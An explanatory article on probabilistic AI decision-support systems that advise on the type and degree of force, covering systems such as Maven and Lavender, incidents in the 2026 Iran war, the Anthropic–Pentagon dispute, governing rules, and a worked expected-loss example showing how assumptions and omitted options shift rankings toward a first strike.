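# Probabilistic AI recommendations on the type and degree of force in crisis decisions

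## What a force recommendation is and who receives it

A force recommendation is a computer system's advice on whether a state should use force, of what kind and on what scale. The software behind it is a decision-support system, which informs or advises a human decision without carrying it out. The International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned Arthur Holland Michel to study the military versions of these systems. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the resulting study, describes navigation apps and the product suggestions on shopping sites as civilian counterparts of the tools that armed forces use to plan routes or warn of incoming missiles.

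Older military systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a system that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same figures. A machine learning system builds its own rules from past examples, and its answers are probabilities. Given satellite images, intercepted messages and news reports from a crisis, it could estimate the probability of an attack and of each response's possible outcomes, then rank the responses, which might range from restraint to large-scale force. It may also give different answers to nearly identical inputs, and its users may not be able to find out why.

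An estimate of the probability of an attack is hardest to check in the cases where a government would most like to rely on it, because wars between states are rare and the crises that come before them differ a great deal. A company that runs a shopping site, by contrast, has millions of purchases to learn from and soon finds out whether its suggestions were good.

Estimates of how close governments are to using such advice are partly guesswork. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, knew of no AI-based decision support used directly in decisions to resort to force, though intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse the material on which those decisions rest. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, call more direct use "imminent and inevitable" but concede that this expectation is speculative.

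### Type and degree

A force recommendation has a type, which is the kind of action it favours, and a degree, which covers the action's scale, targets and duration. A course of action is a complete option open to the decision maker, including doing nothing. The list includes diplomatic pressure, which isn't force, because a ranking has to compare force with alternatives. The entries below are invented examples.

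| Type | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic pressure | A private warning to the rival's ambassador | Expulsion of all the rival's diplomats and a campaign for sanctions |
| Cyber operation | An hour's outage at one radar station | Weeks without electricity in several cities |
| Blockade | Inspection of ships bound for one port | Closure of the whole coast with no end date |
| Air strike | One night strike on an empty launch site | A month of strikes on bases and command centres |
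| Nuclear use | One small weapon over open sea | An attack on all the rival's nuclear forces |

The type of force alone is a poor guide to its severity. A cyber operation that cut off electricity for weeks would probably kill more people than bombing an empty launch site, even though it sounds milder. An adviser who hears only that the system favours "a cyber option" still needs to know the degree of force it recommends.

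### Describing, predicting and prescribing

Suppose a government sees its neighbour moving missile launchers towards their shared border. A descriptive system would count the launchers in satellite images and report that forty have left their bases since Monday. A predictive system would estimate a 70% chance of an attack within three days, or forecast how the neighbour would react to a blockade. A prescriptive system would recommend a course of action, for instance by ranking a blockade first, a limited air strike second and waiting third.

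One output can combine an estimate with a recommendation. The ICRC gives the battlefield example of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and, in the same sentence, names long-range artillery as the best response. An officer could accept the 85% and still reject the artillery, because that choice also depends on what else the artillery would hit, how the enemy would respond, and what the officer is trying to achieve. It is also worth separating the two in a crisis ranking, where going from "an attack is likely" to "strike first" requires far more additional judgments.

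Even descriptions are uncertain. A machine learning system identifies a missile by how closely an object resembles the things people labelled as missiles in its training data, so a count such as "forty launchers" is an estimate. Predictive systems also infer what no sensor observed, such as a convoy's destination from its size, speed and direction. In a crisis, they often need to infer what a government intends, and the government may not have decided yet. The ICRC urges particular caution with tools that predict or recommend, partly because more complex tasks involve more built-in assumptions.

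### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

The resort to force is a state's decision to begin using armed force against another. A few political leaders make this decision after hours or weeks of argument, and the United Nations Charter governs it. Choosing targets during a war is a different decision, which military officers make repeatedly under international humanitarian law. Erskine and Miller complain that research and diplomacy have concentrated on this second kind of decision, focusing on autonomous weapons and the target-recommending software Israel has used in Gaza, and have neglected the decision to resort to force, which is made in what they call the war-room.

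Anyone judging AI advice on the resort to force has to borrow evidence from targeting, where AI has a longer record. But *Stop Saying “AI” (2026)*, a paper on military debates about the technology, warns that a criticism of one type of system doesn't always apply to another. Concerns about people deferring to a machine's output plausibly do apply to both. Erskine and Miller expect this habit to appear in the war-room as it has on the battlefield, since the users are human in both places. Accuracy figures from targeting are less likely to apply, because a targeting system handles many similar cases and its operators can sometimes learn afterwards what they hit, whereas a system that advises on starting a war might face one serious test in a decade.

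In automated self-defence, no human makes the decision to respond. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), the international lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray thought this was most likely in cyber operations, where an attack can move too fast for a human to respond. Programmers would have to decide in advance what counts as an armed attack, which counter-attack to launch and how to keep it within the law. Automated self-defence could also occur between unmanned underwater vehicles, if one fired and the other fired back. Two states with such systems might enter an armed conflict "without either immediately knowing it". Deeks and colleagues would limit the automatic response to the smallest effect that halts the attack, and use an alarm to bring in a human for everything after that.

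Governments have largely ruled out automation for nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller point to repeated American pledges and to the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear use. Such pledges don't determine what the person giving the order has read beforehand. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs compiled by Erskine, the political scientist Benjamin Zala distinguishes the risk of taking the human out of the decision from the risk of giving the human AI-assisted assessments, above all in early warning of an attack. He would restrict what such warning data is used for, and would use AI first for tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres and checking compliance with arms control.

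In practice, advice can also come close to automation. The ICRC notes that when one system merges many steps of analysis into a single proposal, the human may only be able to approve or reject it. A leader with two minutes to consider one proposal still formally makes the decision, but it is less clear how much the leader adds to it.

### Four uses foreseen in 2018

Deeks and colleagues wrote before language models became widely available, but their account of what governments would want from machine learning still holds up well. The uses they described for informing human decisions fall into four groups, based on the question each would answer.

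The first is predicting an attack. A state that fears an attack wants to know how likely the activity it can see, such as troop movements or weapons stockpiling, is to lead to one, and how severe the attack would be. Judging the answer requires two concepts. The base rate is how often an event happens in comparable cases, before considering any evidence about the present case. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

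Deeks and colleagues explain why both are hard to establish for wars. States use force in such varied circumstances that comparing cases may be irrelevant. Some governments mass troops to extract a concession without intending to attack, and they cite Iraq's movements towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s as an example. The world has also recognised few incidents since 1945 as armed attacks, and Deeks and colleagues suggest that states might do well to postpone this kind of algorithm until they have enough data. They considered detecting a cyber attack in progress much more tractable, because such attacks leave measurable patterns in network traffic.

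The next step is to compare the damage from acting with the damage from not acting. Deeks and colleagues list three quantities that a threatened state would want to know: the damage it might suffer if it holds back, the damage it might cause by striking first when no attack was coming, and the damage its enemy would inflict in reply to a first strike. Expected loss combines these by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Health officials routinely weigh false alarms against missed cases this way. Deeks and colleagues doubted that political and military leaders do anything so detailed before a war, and thought that machine learning might push them to. That would make their decisions more disciplined, though an expected loss is no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate it.

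Machine learning might also help a state find alternatives to force, by estimating whether a peaceful measure would be enough to deal with the attack. This bears on the legal test of necessity. If force is necessary, machine learning might help the state decide how much to use, which bears on the test of proportionality. In an example from Deeks and colleagues, an algorithm advises the defender to hit a particular command centre instead of a missile installation, because that would stop the attack more effectively. They recognised that proportionality covers the overall harm to the other state, not just the damage from a single strike, but still thought that a workable solution "may only be a matter of time".

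That optimism is in tension with their own point that machine learning relies on correlation rather than causation. To say that a blockade would have been enough, a system must estimate the effects of a choice that nobody made in most past crises.

### From the sensor to the leader

In an article on military command, van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues divide the work into sensing, processing, sensemaking and decision support. Assaad and Williams describe an imaginary system that shows how these stages might connect in a crisis. One set of models monitors sensor data for departures from peacetime, such as missile launches or unusual traffic on strategic routes. Another looks for oddities in intelligence reports, news and transcripts. Their results feed a threat analysis, which goes to the decision maker and to a third set of models. This third set combines the analysis with data on geography,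 military resources and the adversary's movements, and suggests strategies.

With this design, a leader who reads the threat analysis and then a proposed strategy that fits it may wrongly feel that two independent sources agree. Both rest on the same estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, both are wrong.

Probabilities enter at every stage of this chain, and they can be lost between stages. Suppose one model estimates an 80% chance that the launchers in the satellite images carry live missiles. A second model estimates the chance of attack at 60% if they do and 10% if they don't. The correct overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. If the second model receives "live missiles" as fact, the threat analysis will show 60%, and readers further up the chain can't see that the extra ten points came from leaving out the first model's uncertainty. Deeks and colleagues call the general problem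 a cascade, in which a small bias in one algorithm's output skews the next algorithm's input, and so on up the chain.

The system uses more probabilities when it compares options. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) argues against optimism about using AI for two judgements from the ethics of war that seem suited to probabilistic estimation: how likely force is to succeed, and how likely it is to lead to escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of the conflict. A ranking may include a dozen such probabilities without showing any of them to the adviser.

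The next recipients are the military staff. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that commanders most want AI support at the operational level of war, where they have to combine a lot of information quickly. The ICRC study cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut the time for developing courses of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes. This also leaves staff officers less time to question one another's assumptions.

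Staff officers write for busy people, so a model's number rarely reaches senior decision-makers in its original form. If a briefing paper turns 70% into "likely", its reader can't tell whether the model gave 60% or 80%, and the difference could matter for a decision to strike first. An alarm that sounds above a fixed level loses even more information, because it reduces every probability to a yes or a no. Whoever set that level may have done so years earlier, with a different rival in mind.

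Large governments also have the problem of too many systems. Erskine and Miller observe that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and that each may build its own AI tools. The president might then receive competing assessments, or a single one that either combines them or keeps only what they all agree on. If one agency's model gives 20% and another's gives 80%, an average of 50% looks like ordinary uncertainty and hides the disagreement between the models.

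A force recommendation ultimately reaches very few people. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Deeks and colleagues worried that telling a leader the chance of attack is 90%, without explaining where the figure came from, would invite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They proposed that the system show the evidence behind its estimate, such as satellite images of troop movements and the rival's past behaviour in similar circumstances. Leaders could then add what they know from other sources and notice what the analysis lacks.

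However, showing the grounds for a probability does not reveal the courses of action that the software or the staff removed before the list reached the leader. An adviser can question every probability on the list and still miss an option that was left out. Deeks and colleagues point out that algorithms may shape the range of options as well as the case for each.

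## Systems in use and the rules that cover them

In 2026, armed forces used AI decision-support systems mostly to help officers choose targets and plan operations in wars that had already begun. The table shows what six military systems produce.

| System | User | Output | Ranking or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | US forces; NATO has its own version | Possible targets, with a proposed weapon for each | Ranks targets |
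| Thunderforge | US regional commands | Draft campaign plans and simulations of them | Compares whole plans |
| GenAI.mil | US military and civilian staff | Text, in answer to almost any question | Either, if the user asks |
| Gospel | Israel | Sites to strike | Suggests targets; scoring not public |
| Lavender | Israel | Suspected militants | A score from 1 to 100, by press accounts |
| Delta | Ukraine | A shared map of the battlefield | Mainly descriptive |

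### The Maven Smart System

Palantir, an American software company, built this platform for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone footage. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, calls Maven the US military's primary AI operating system. In March 2026 Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

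Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals from more than 150 sources. Image-recognition models search this material for military objects, and the screen shows possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. These details come from Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which drew partly on Palantir's own demonstrations. During the war with Iran, Maven also ranked targets by priority, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

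Maven's output ranks targets to strike but doesn't include the option of taking no action. The public descriptions also don't mention any estimate of how the enemy would respond.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imaginary system that shows more uncertainty. It lists each target with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. When one target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The officers then have to weigh the risk of the target escaping against the added danger to civilians. The system's estimates still concern a single strike, not the course of a war.

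Official figures for Maven measure speed and volume, not accuracy. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes two Pentagon officials speaking on the record in September 2026. James Mazol put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

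Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth told a Palantir conference that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that an Army corps using Maven matched a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with roughly 20 people. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Officers no longer have to reconcile those systems, but they have fewer independent sources that might contradict Maven.

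NATO's version received initial security approval in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation on US networks can take 18 months. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, finds that the main obstacles to using such software in alliances are political and bureaucratic. Coalition staff have used "enormous spreadsheets" to track the limits each country places on its own forces. Software that ranks options for an alliance would need those limits too, or it might favor an option that depends on bases or aircraft an ally won't provide.

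### Planning tools and chatbots

Thunderforge comes closer to ranking courses of action. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the project in March 2025 with Scale AI as its main contractor. It was meant to help staff in the Indo-Pacific and European commands draft campaign plans and test them in simulations. An adviser who received a comparison of simulated plans would need to know the simulation's assumptions about the enemy, because they could determine which plan ranked first.

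The US Air Force has tested software on the narrower job of drafting courses of action. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called DASH at a battle laboratory linked to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The organisers compared officers' answers to battle-management problems with those of commercial software. The software answered in seconds rather than minutes and proposed many more options, but a general involved in the programme said after an early round that not all of its options were workable.

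That caveat matters more than the speed. If software drafts fifty plans in ten seconds and ten of them would fail, the staff still have to find those ten. A figure for the share of workable plans means little unless the staff know who judged them and by what standard. Some faults are easy to check, such as an aircraft without the fuel to reach its target. But whether a blockade is workable depends on what the rival government does next, so an adviser could learn little about a crisis from a high score on battle-management problems.

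The Jerusalem Post describes GenAI.mil as a secure platform that gives millions of service members and civilian staff access to generative models on both classified and unclassified networks. Its output is not fixed, so a staff officer who asks a chatbot to compare a blockade with an air strike will probably get a comparison, with percentages if they ask for them. A force recommendation could therefore enter a briefing paper without anyone having bought, tested or approved a system for that purpose.

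### Lavender, and the step from a score to a strike

Outside the United States, the best-known systems are Israeli. In an interview for *When algorithms join battlefield* (Novruz, 2026), the security expert Ryan Colloway describes Gospel as software that suggests strike targets and Lavender as software that identifies suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

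If the magazine's account is right, someone had to choose the minimum score that made a person a target. For example, if 1,000 people scored 90 or more and 5,000 scored 80 or more, lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 would add 4,000 people to the target list. The software would have rated these people less likely to be militants than those already on the list. A commander under pressure to produce more targets could get them this way without changing the software, the data or anyone's score.

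A score of 83 can be read as an 83% probability only if someone has checked that about 83% of the people with that score really were militants. In a crisis, an estimated 70% chance of attack needs the same calibration check before anyone can take it at face value. Even then, it becomes a reason to strike only once someone decides that 70% is enough.

Ukraine's Delta system mainly gives its forces a common picture of the battlefield. Ukrainian forces also received target coordinates through Maven in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware.

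Much less is public about China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jing'an, a private Chinese firm, claimed to have tracked more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft in the weeks before the Iran war by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate stealth communications, but still found the rise of such companies worrying. Even if the claim is true, it concerns the location of ships and aircraft, not the advice Chinese commanders or leaders receive.

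### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have confirmed that their forces used Maven in the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that AI helped staff process information while humans made the final decisions on what to strike and when.

The evidence on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for intelligence analysis, help with selecting targets and battlefield simulations. The Jerusalem Post adds that it ran "what-if" scenarios that had previously taken analysts hours. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Maven with Claude embedded in it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports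 that US forces actually struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Neither figure shows how many suggestions officers rejected, which would be far more useful for judging how closely they checked them.

On that first day, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg put the death toll at 123 children, while a UN-backed fact-finding mission put it at more than 150 people. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. More than six months later, the Pentagon had neither publicly acknowledged responsibility nor released its investigation, as members of Congress complained in a letter described in Common Dreams' *70+ House Democrats Demand Pentagon Accountability for Iran Wedding Massacre*.

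Unnamed officials are the source of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike. They told Bloomberg that the site had once been part of a military compound, was later walled off from it, and then operated openly as a school. An intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the main target database, so the database still listed the site as military. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault that left less time to check targets.

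According to this account, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the analyst's note never reached commanders, but CNN reported that commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). The first account describes a failure of databases, and the second describes a failure of command. Neither account contains evidence that the software decided by itself to attack a school. If the database was wrong, Maven could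 have ranked the school as a target while working as designed, and a high confidence level would have falsely reassured officers.

Another incident from the same war is closer to a crisis decision, though the reporting on it also relies on unnamed sources. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that an intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's four sources, as relayed in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public material with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated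 it.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error. One source said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

In this account, people planned to board the ship based on a description from the chatbot, which did not itself recommend force. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it put an unchecked guess into a format that commanders are used to trusting. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

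Congress has begun to examine what military AI means for human rights. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on the subject on 16 September, which it had announced in a June notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

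Days later, three senior Democratic senators asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate both Minab and the Chinese ship. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their concern that AI errors in intelligence could become the "impetus for a kinetic action against a nuclear-armed adversary". It also notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure.

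### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was in open conflict with the US government over the terms of use while its model was reportedly being used to help plan strikes. According to Novruz, tensions escalated after US forces used Claude in a January 2026 raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic objected that its terms prohibited Claude's use for violence, weapons development and surveillance.

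The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its safeguards. The company refused, mainly over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and argued that such uses went beyond what the technology could safely do. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and wrote that "America’s warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech."

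On 27 February, hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth gave the military up to six months to replace it, which suggests it was already deeply built into the military's work. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI then agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the same week that AI shouldn't be trusted with decisions about fighting wars.

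Both sides had a serious point. Elected governments don't normally let a supplier decide which lawful military operations they may carry out, but a supplier may know better than its customer where its product fails. The two main points in dispute, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, matter less for force recommendations than the publicity suggests. Autonomous weapons act without a human decision, so a ban on them wouldn't cover a model that ranks options for a human to choose from. A company could forbid both uses and still let a government ask its model whether to bomb a neighbour.

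### Why the record stops short of the war-room

Targeting involves many users and leaves evidence that reporters and investigators can follow, such as craters and contracts, while advice to a president leaves very little. Even for targeting, outsiders struggle to establish which technologies a system contains or what part it played in a particular use of force. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give this warning about their own review of Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and present their findings as signs of a trend. The possible strategic uses they list include early warning and the analysis of courses of action, both of which would matter before a war.

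Some companies claim to predict what governments will do. In Fortune (2024), Anshu Roy, the chief executive of Rhombus Power, said that AI would give national security officials "the ability to predict what your adversaries are likely to do". His company's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages. To judge its accuracy, an adviser would need a list of its past forecasts, including the attacks it predicted that never happened.

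The record is also skewed by who supplies it. Officials and vendors announce successes, while the failures at Minab and in the Middle East became public through leaks. An error that officers caught, or a good recommendation that prevented a strike, would probably never appear in the record. Nobody outside the governments concerned can calculate an error rate from it.

### The rules

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates it, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a human has selected.

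The Pentagon's directive doesn't cover software that ranks targets or courses of action for a commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who wrote after the start of the Iran war, still treat this as current policy and want the Pentagon to amend the directive. They argue that the omission rests on a mistaken belief that a system preserves human judgment as long as it only advises. In their view, the software has already shaped the decision by the time a human sees it.

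Palantir and Admiral Cooper would presumably answer that human judgment already governs the use of force, because humans select and approve every target. Minab weakens that answer, since on every published account humans had the final say and the strike went ahead. But it is hard to decide which software an extended directive should cover. Covering any software that influences a decision on force would include maps, spreadsheets and GenAI.mil, while covering only products sold for targeting would have left out the chatbot in the Chinese ship incident. It might work better to regulate how software is used, for example by requiring checks on any AI-generated claim that supports a proposal to use force, whichever program produced it.

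A Pentagon directive also binds only the Pentagon. It does not cover the president or the civilian intelligence agencies, though they would be central to any decision to go to war. National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, covered more of the government. The three senators criticised the Trump administration for revoking it.

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, addresses AI across the military domain, not only in weapons. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including humanitarian law, human rights law and the UN Charter, which governs the resort to force. That wording is broad enough to include a system that advises a leader on whether to start a war. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify how a government should test such a system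 or what its users must check.

Commitments on nuclear weapons go further. Besides the agreement between Biden and Xi, the United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice that come before it. The pledge still allows AI to contribute to that advice. If an officer passes on a model's estimate of an incoming attack, a human is involved in informing the decision, even if the officer cannot check the estimate.

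## How a system ranks the options

To rank the options in a crisis, a system has to estimate the threat, generate options, predict what each would lead to, attach a loss to each outcome, add up the expected losses and sort the results. Several programs and people may share these steps. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists examples of tasks that officials and companies have proposed for military AI. The list includes early warning of preparations for war, generating courses of action and forecasting their chances of success, but not deciding how bad each outcome would be. Someone has to make that judgement to produce a ranking, and the adviser may not be told about it.

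### A worked example

Suppose a rival masses forces near the border, and the government can wait, reinforce its defences or strike first. The system starts by estimating *p*, the probability that the rival will attack. A model can learn to do this from past crises, but people choose those crises and decide what counts as an attack when they label them. If they count border skirmishes as attacks, *p* will probably be higher than if they count only invasions, even though the evidence about the rival is the same.

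Staff officers might then type in these three options, or software might draft dozens by combining the forces and measures that someone has entered. If software drafts them, the ranking won't include an offer of talks unless someone entered diplomacy as a measure.

The system then predicts the outcome of each option, using statistics from past battles or a simulation. Suppose a simulation gives the reinforced defences a 75% chance of holding if the rival attacks. Officials assign a loss of 20 to an attack that the defences stop and 80 to one that breaks through. If the rival attacks, the expected loss from reinforcing is therefore 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80, or 35.

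The unit of loss is arbitrary. One point could stand for a thousand deaths, or for some mix of deaths, money and lost territory, and multiplying every loss by ten would not change the ranking. Software could also infer the losses from leaders' choices in earlier crises, but the current government may have different priorities.

An option's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability, which is *p* for an attack and 1 − *p* for no attack. For reinforcing, that is 35*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 30*p*. For waiting it is 60*p*, and for striking first it is 50 − 20*p*.

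| Option | Loss if the rival will attack | Loss if it won't | Expected loss at *p* = 0.10 | At *p* = 0.70 | At *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 0 | 6 | 42 | 57 |
| Reinforce | 35 | 5 | 8 | 26 | 33.5 |
| Strike first | 30 | 50 | 48 | 36 | 31 |

An action threshold is the probability of attack above which a more forceful option has the lower expected loss. The threshold between waiting and reinforcing is about 0.17, where 60*p* equals 5 + 30*p*. The threshold between reinforcing and striking is 0.90, where 5 + 30*p* equals 50 − 20*p*. Even at a 70% chance of attack, reinforcing is better than striking first with these losses, because its expected loss is 26 and the strike's is 36.

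### The political judgement inside the number

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give a formula for the threshold in any choice between acting and holding back:

*p*\* = *c*FP / (*c*FP + *c*FN)

*c*FP is the extra loss from acting when the feared event wasn't going to happen (a false positive), and *c*FN is the extra loss from holding back when it was (a false negative). For a choice between striking and reinforcing, *c*FP is 50 − 5, or 45, and *c*FN is 35 − 30, or 5, so the threshold is 45/50, or 0.90.

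So the high threshold for striking depends on a gap of only five points between two estimates, 35 and 30. If the loss from reinforcing before an attack rises from 35 to 50, *c*FN becomes 20 and the threshold falls to 45/65, or 0.69. At a 70% chance of attack, the expected loss is then 36 for striking first and 36.5 for reinforcing, so the strike moves to the top of the list even though the rival has done nothing new.

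Either of two changes could account for those 15 points. The simulation's estimate of the chance that the defences hold might have fallen from 75% to 50%, since 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 is 50. Or officials might have doubled the loss they assign to an attack that the defences stop, from 20 to 40, since 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 is also 50. A military expert could dispute the first change, which is a claim about combat, but data can't settle the second, which is a political judgement about how many deaths a government should accept to avoid starting a war itself. An adviser who sees only the 50 can't tell which one changed, so it is worth asking for the predicted outcomes and the losses separately.

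Some entries matter much less than one might expect. For example, doubling the loss from striking a rival that wasn't going to attack, from 50 to 100, raises the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.95. It is hard to tell which entries matter most without redoing the calculation.

Leaving out an option can matter more than changing a loss. If the list omits reinforcing, striking ranks above waiting at any probability above 62.5%. At 70%, the system would then recommend striking, even though the probabilities and losses for the remaining options have not changed.

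The example also assumes that the rival's decision doesn't depend on what the government does. At a 20% chance of attack, reinforcing is slightly better than waiting, with an expected loss of 11 rather than 12. If reinforcing alarmed the rival and raised the chance of attack to 30%, its expected loss would be 14 and waiting would be better. A system that uses the same *p* for every option can't account for this effect.

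### Learning from past cases

A system can get its numbers in three main ways, or in a mix of them. The first is to learn from past cases. *Stop Saying “AI”* reports that this approach has been replacing the hand-written decision trees of early systems. In supervised learning, people label examples and the training process adjusts the model until it reproduces the labels as closely as possible.

Engineers call the measure of the remaining mismatch a loss function, which is easy to confuse with the losses in the table above. A low training loss means that the model's answers match its labels. It does not measure whether following those answers would avoid a war.

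Supervised learning suits the first step, estimating *p*, and can help predict the results of combat. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which the analyst Christopher Lawrence used to study how force ratios and other factors relate to the outcome. But a model that predicts who wins battles can't fill in the rest of the table, because a government cares about more than winning.

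Gallitelli, an Italian army major, also warns about overfitting, where a model fits its examples so closely that it fails on new ones. In his example, a product costs $1.00 for 100 grams, $1.50 for 150 and $2.00 for 200. A simple model learns that price rises in proportion to weight, while an overfitted one draws a complicated curve through the same three points and gets the price of 120 grams wrong. The risk is greater with crises because there are few of them and each has many features. With 30 past crises and several hundred measurements of each, some measurement will probably separate the attacks from the bluffs by chance, and its success on past cases would be a poor reason to trust the next *p*.

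### Simulating what happens next

The second way is to generate artificial cases. A simulation plays out each option against a simulated enemy, and a search program keeps the options that score best. In reinforcement learning, a program plays many simulated battles and learns to favour actions that earn more points. People write the rules of the simulated world and decide what earns points.

For example, COA-Bench, the benchmark in Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues' *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), gives each plan a quality score of 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. The researchers chose the three weights as default settings rather than having a model learn them.

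Small changes in such weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a bold plan has an effectiveness of 0.8, a cost of 0.4 and a risk of 0.5, while a cautious plan has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The cautious plan scores higher, by 0.20 to 0.18. If someone moves a tenth of the total weight from cost to effectiveness, the bold plan scores higher, by 0.30 to 0.28.

The result also depends on how good the simulated enemy's plan is. Vidra and colleagues ran 50 invented scenarios in which the friendly side kept the same plan. It won 92% of the time against a single randomly generated enemy plan, and 82% against the plan with the highest quality score out of eight generated. A more elaborate method, in which five specialised programs proposed friendly plans and others attacked them, also won 82% of the time.

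The experiment suggests that an adviser who hears that an option has a 92% chance of success has good reason to ask how many enemy responses the simulation included. The exact figures come from an invented world with simple random planners, and a better enemy plan unsurprisingly makes victory less likely.

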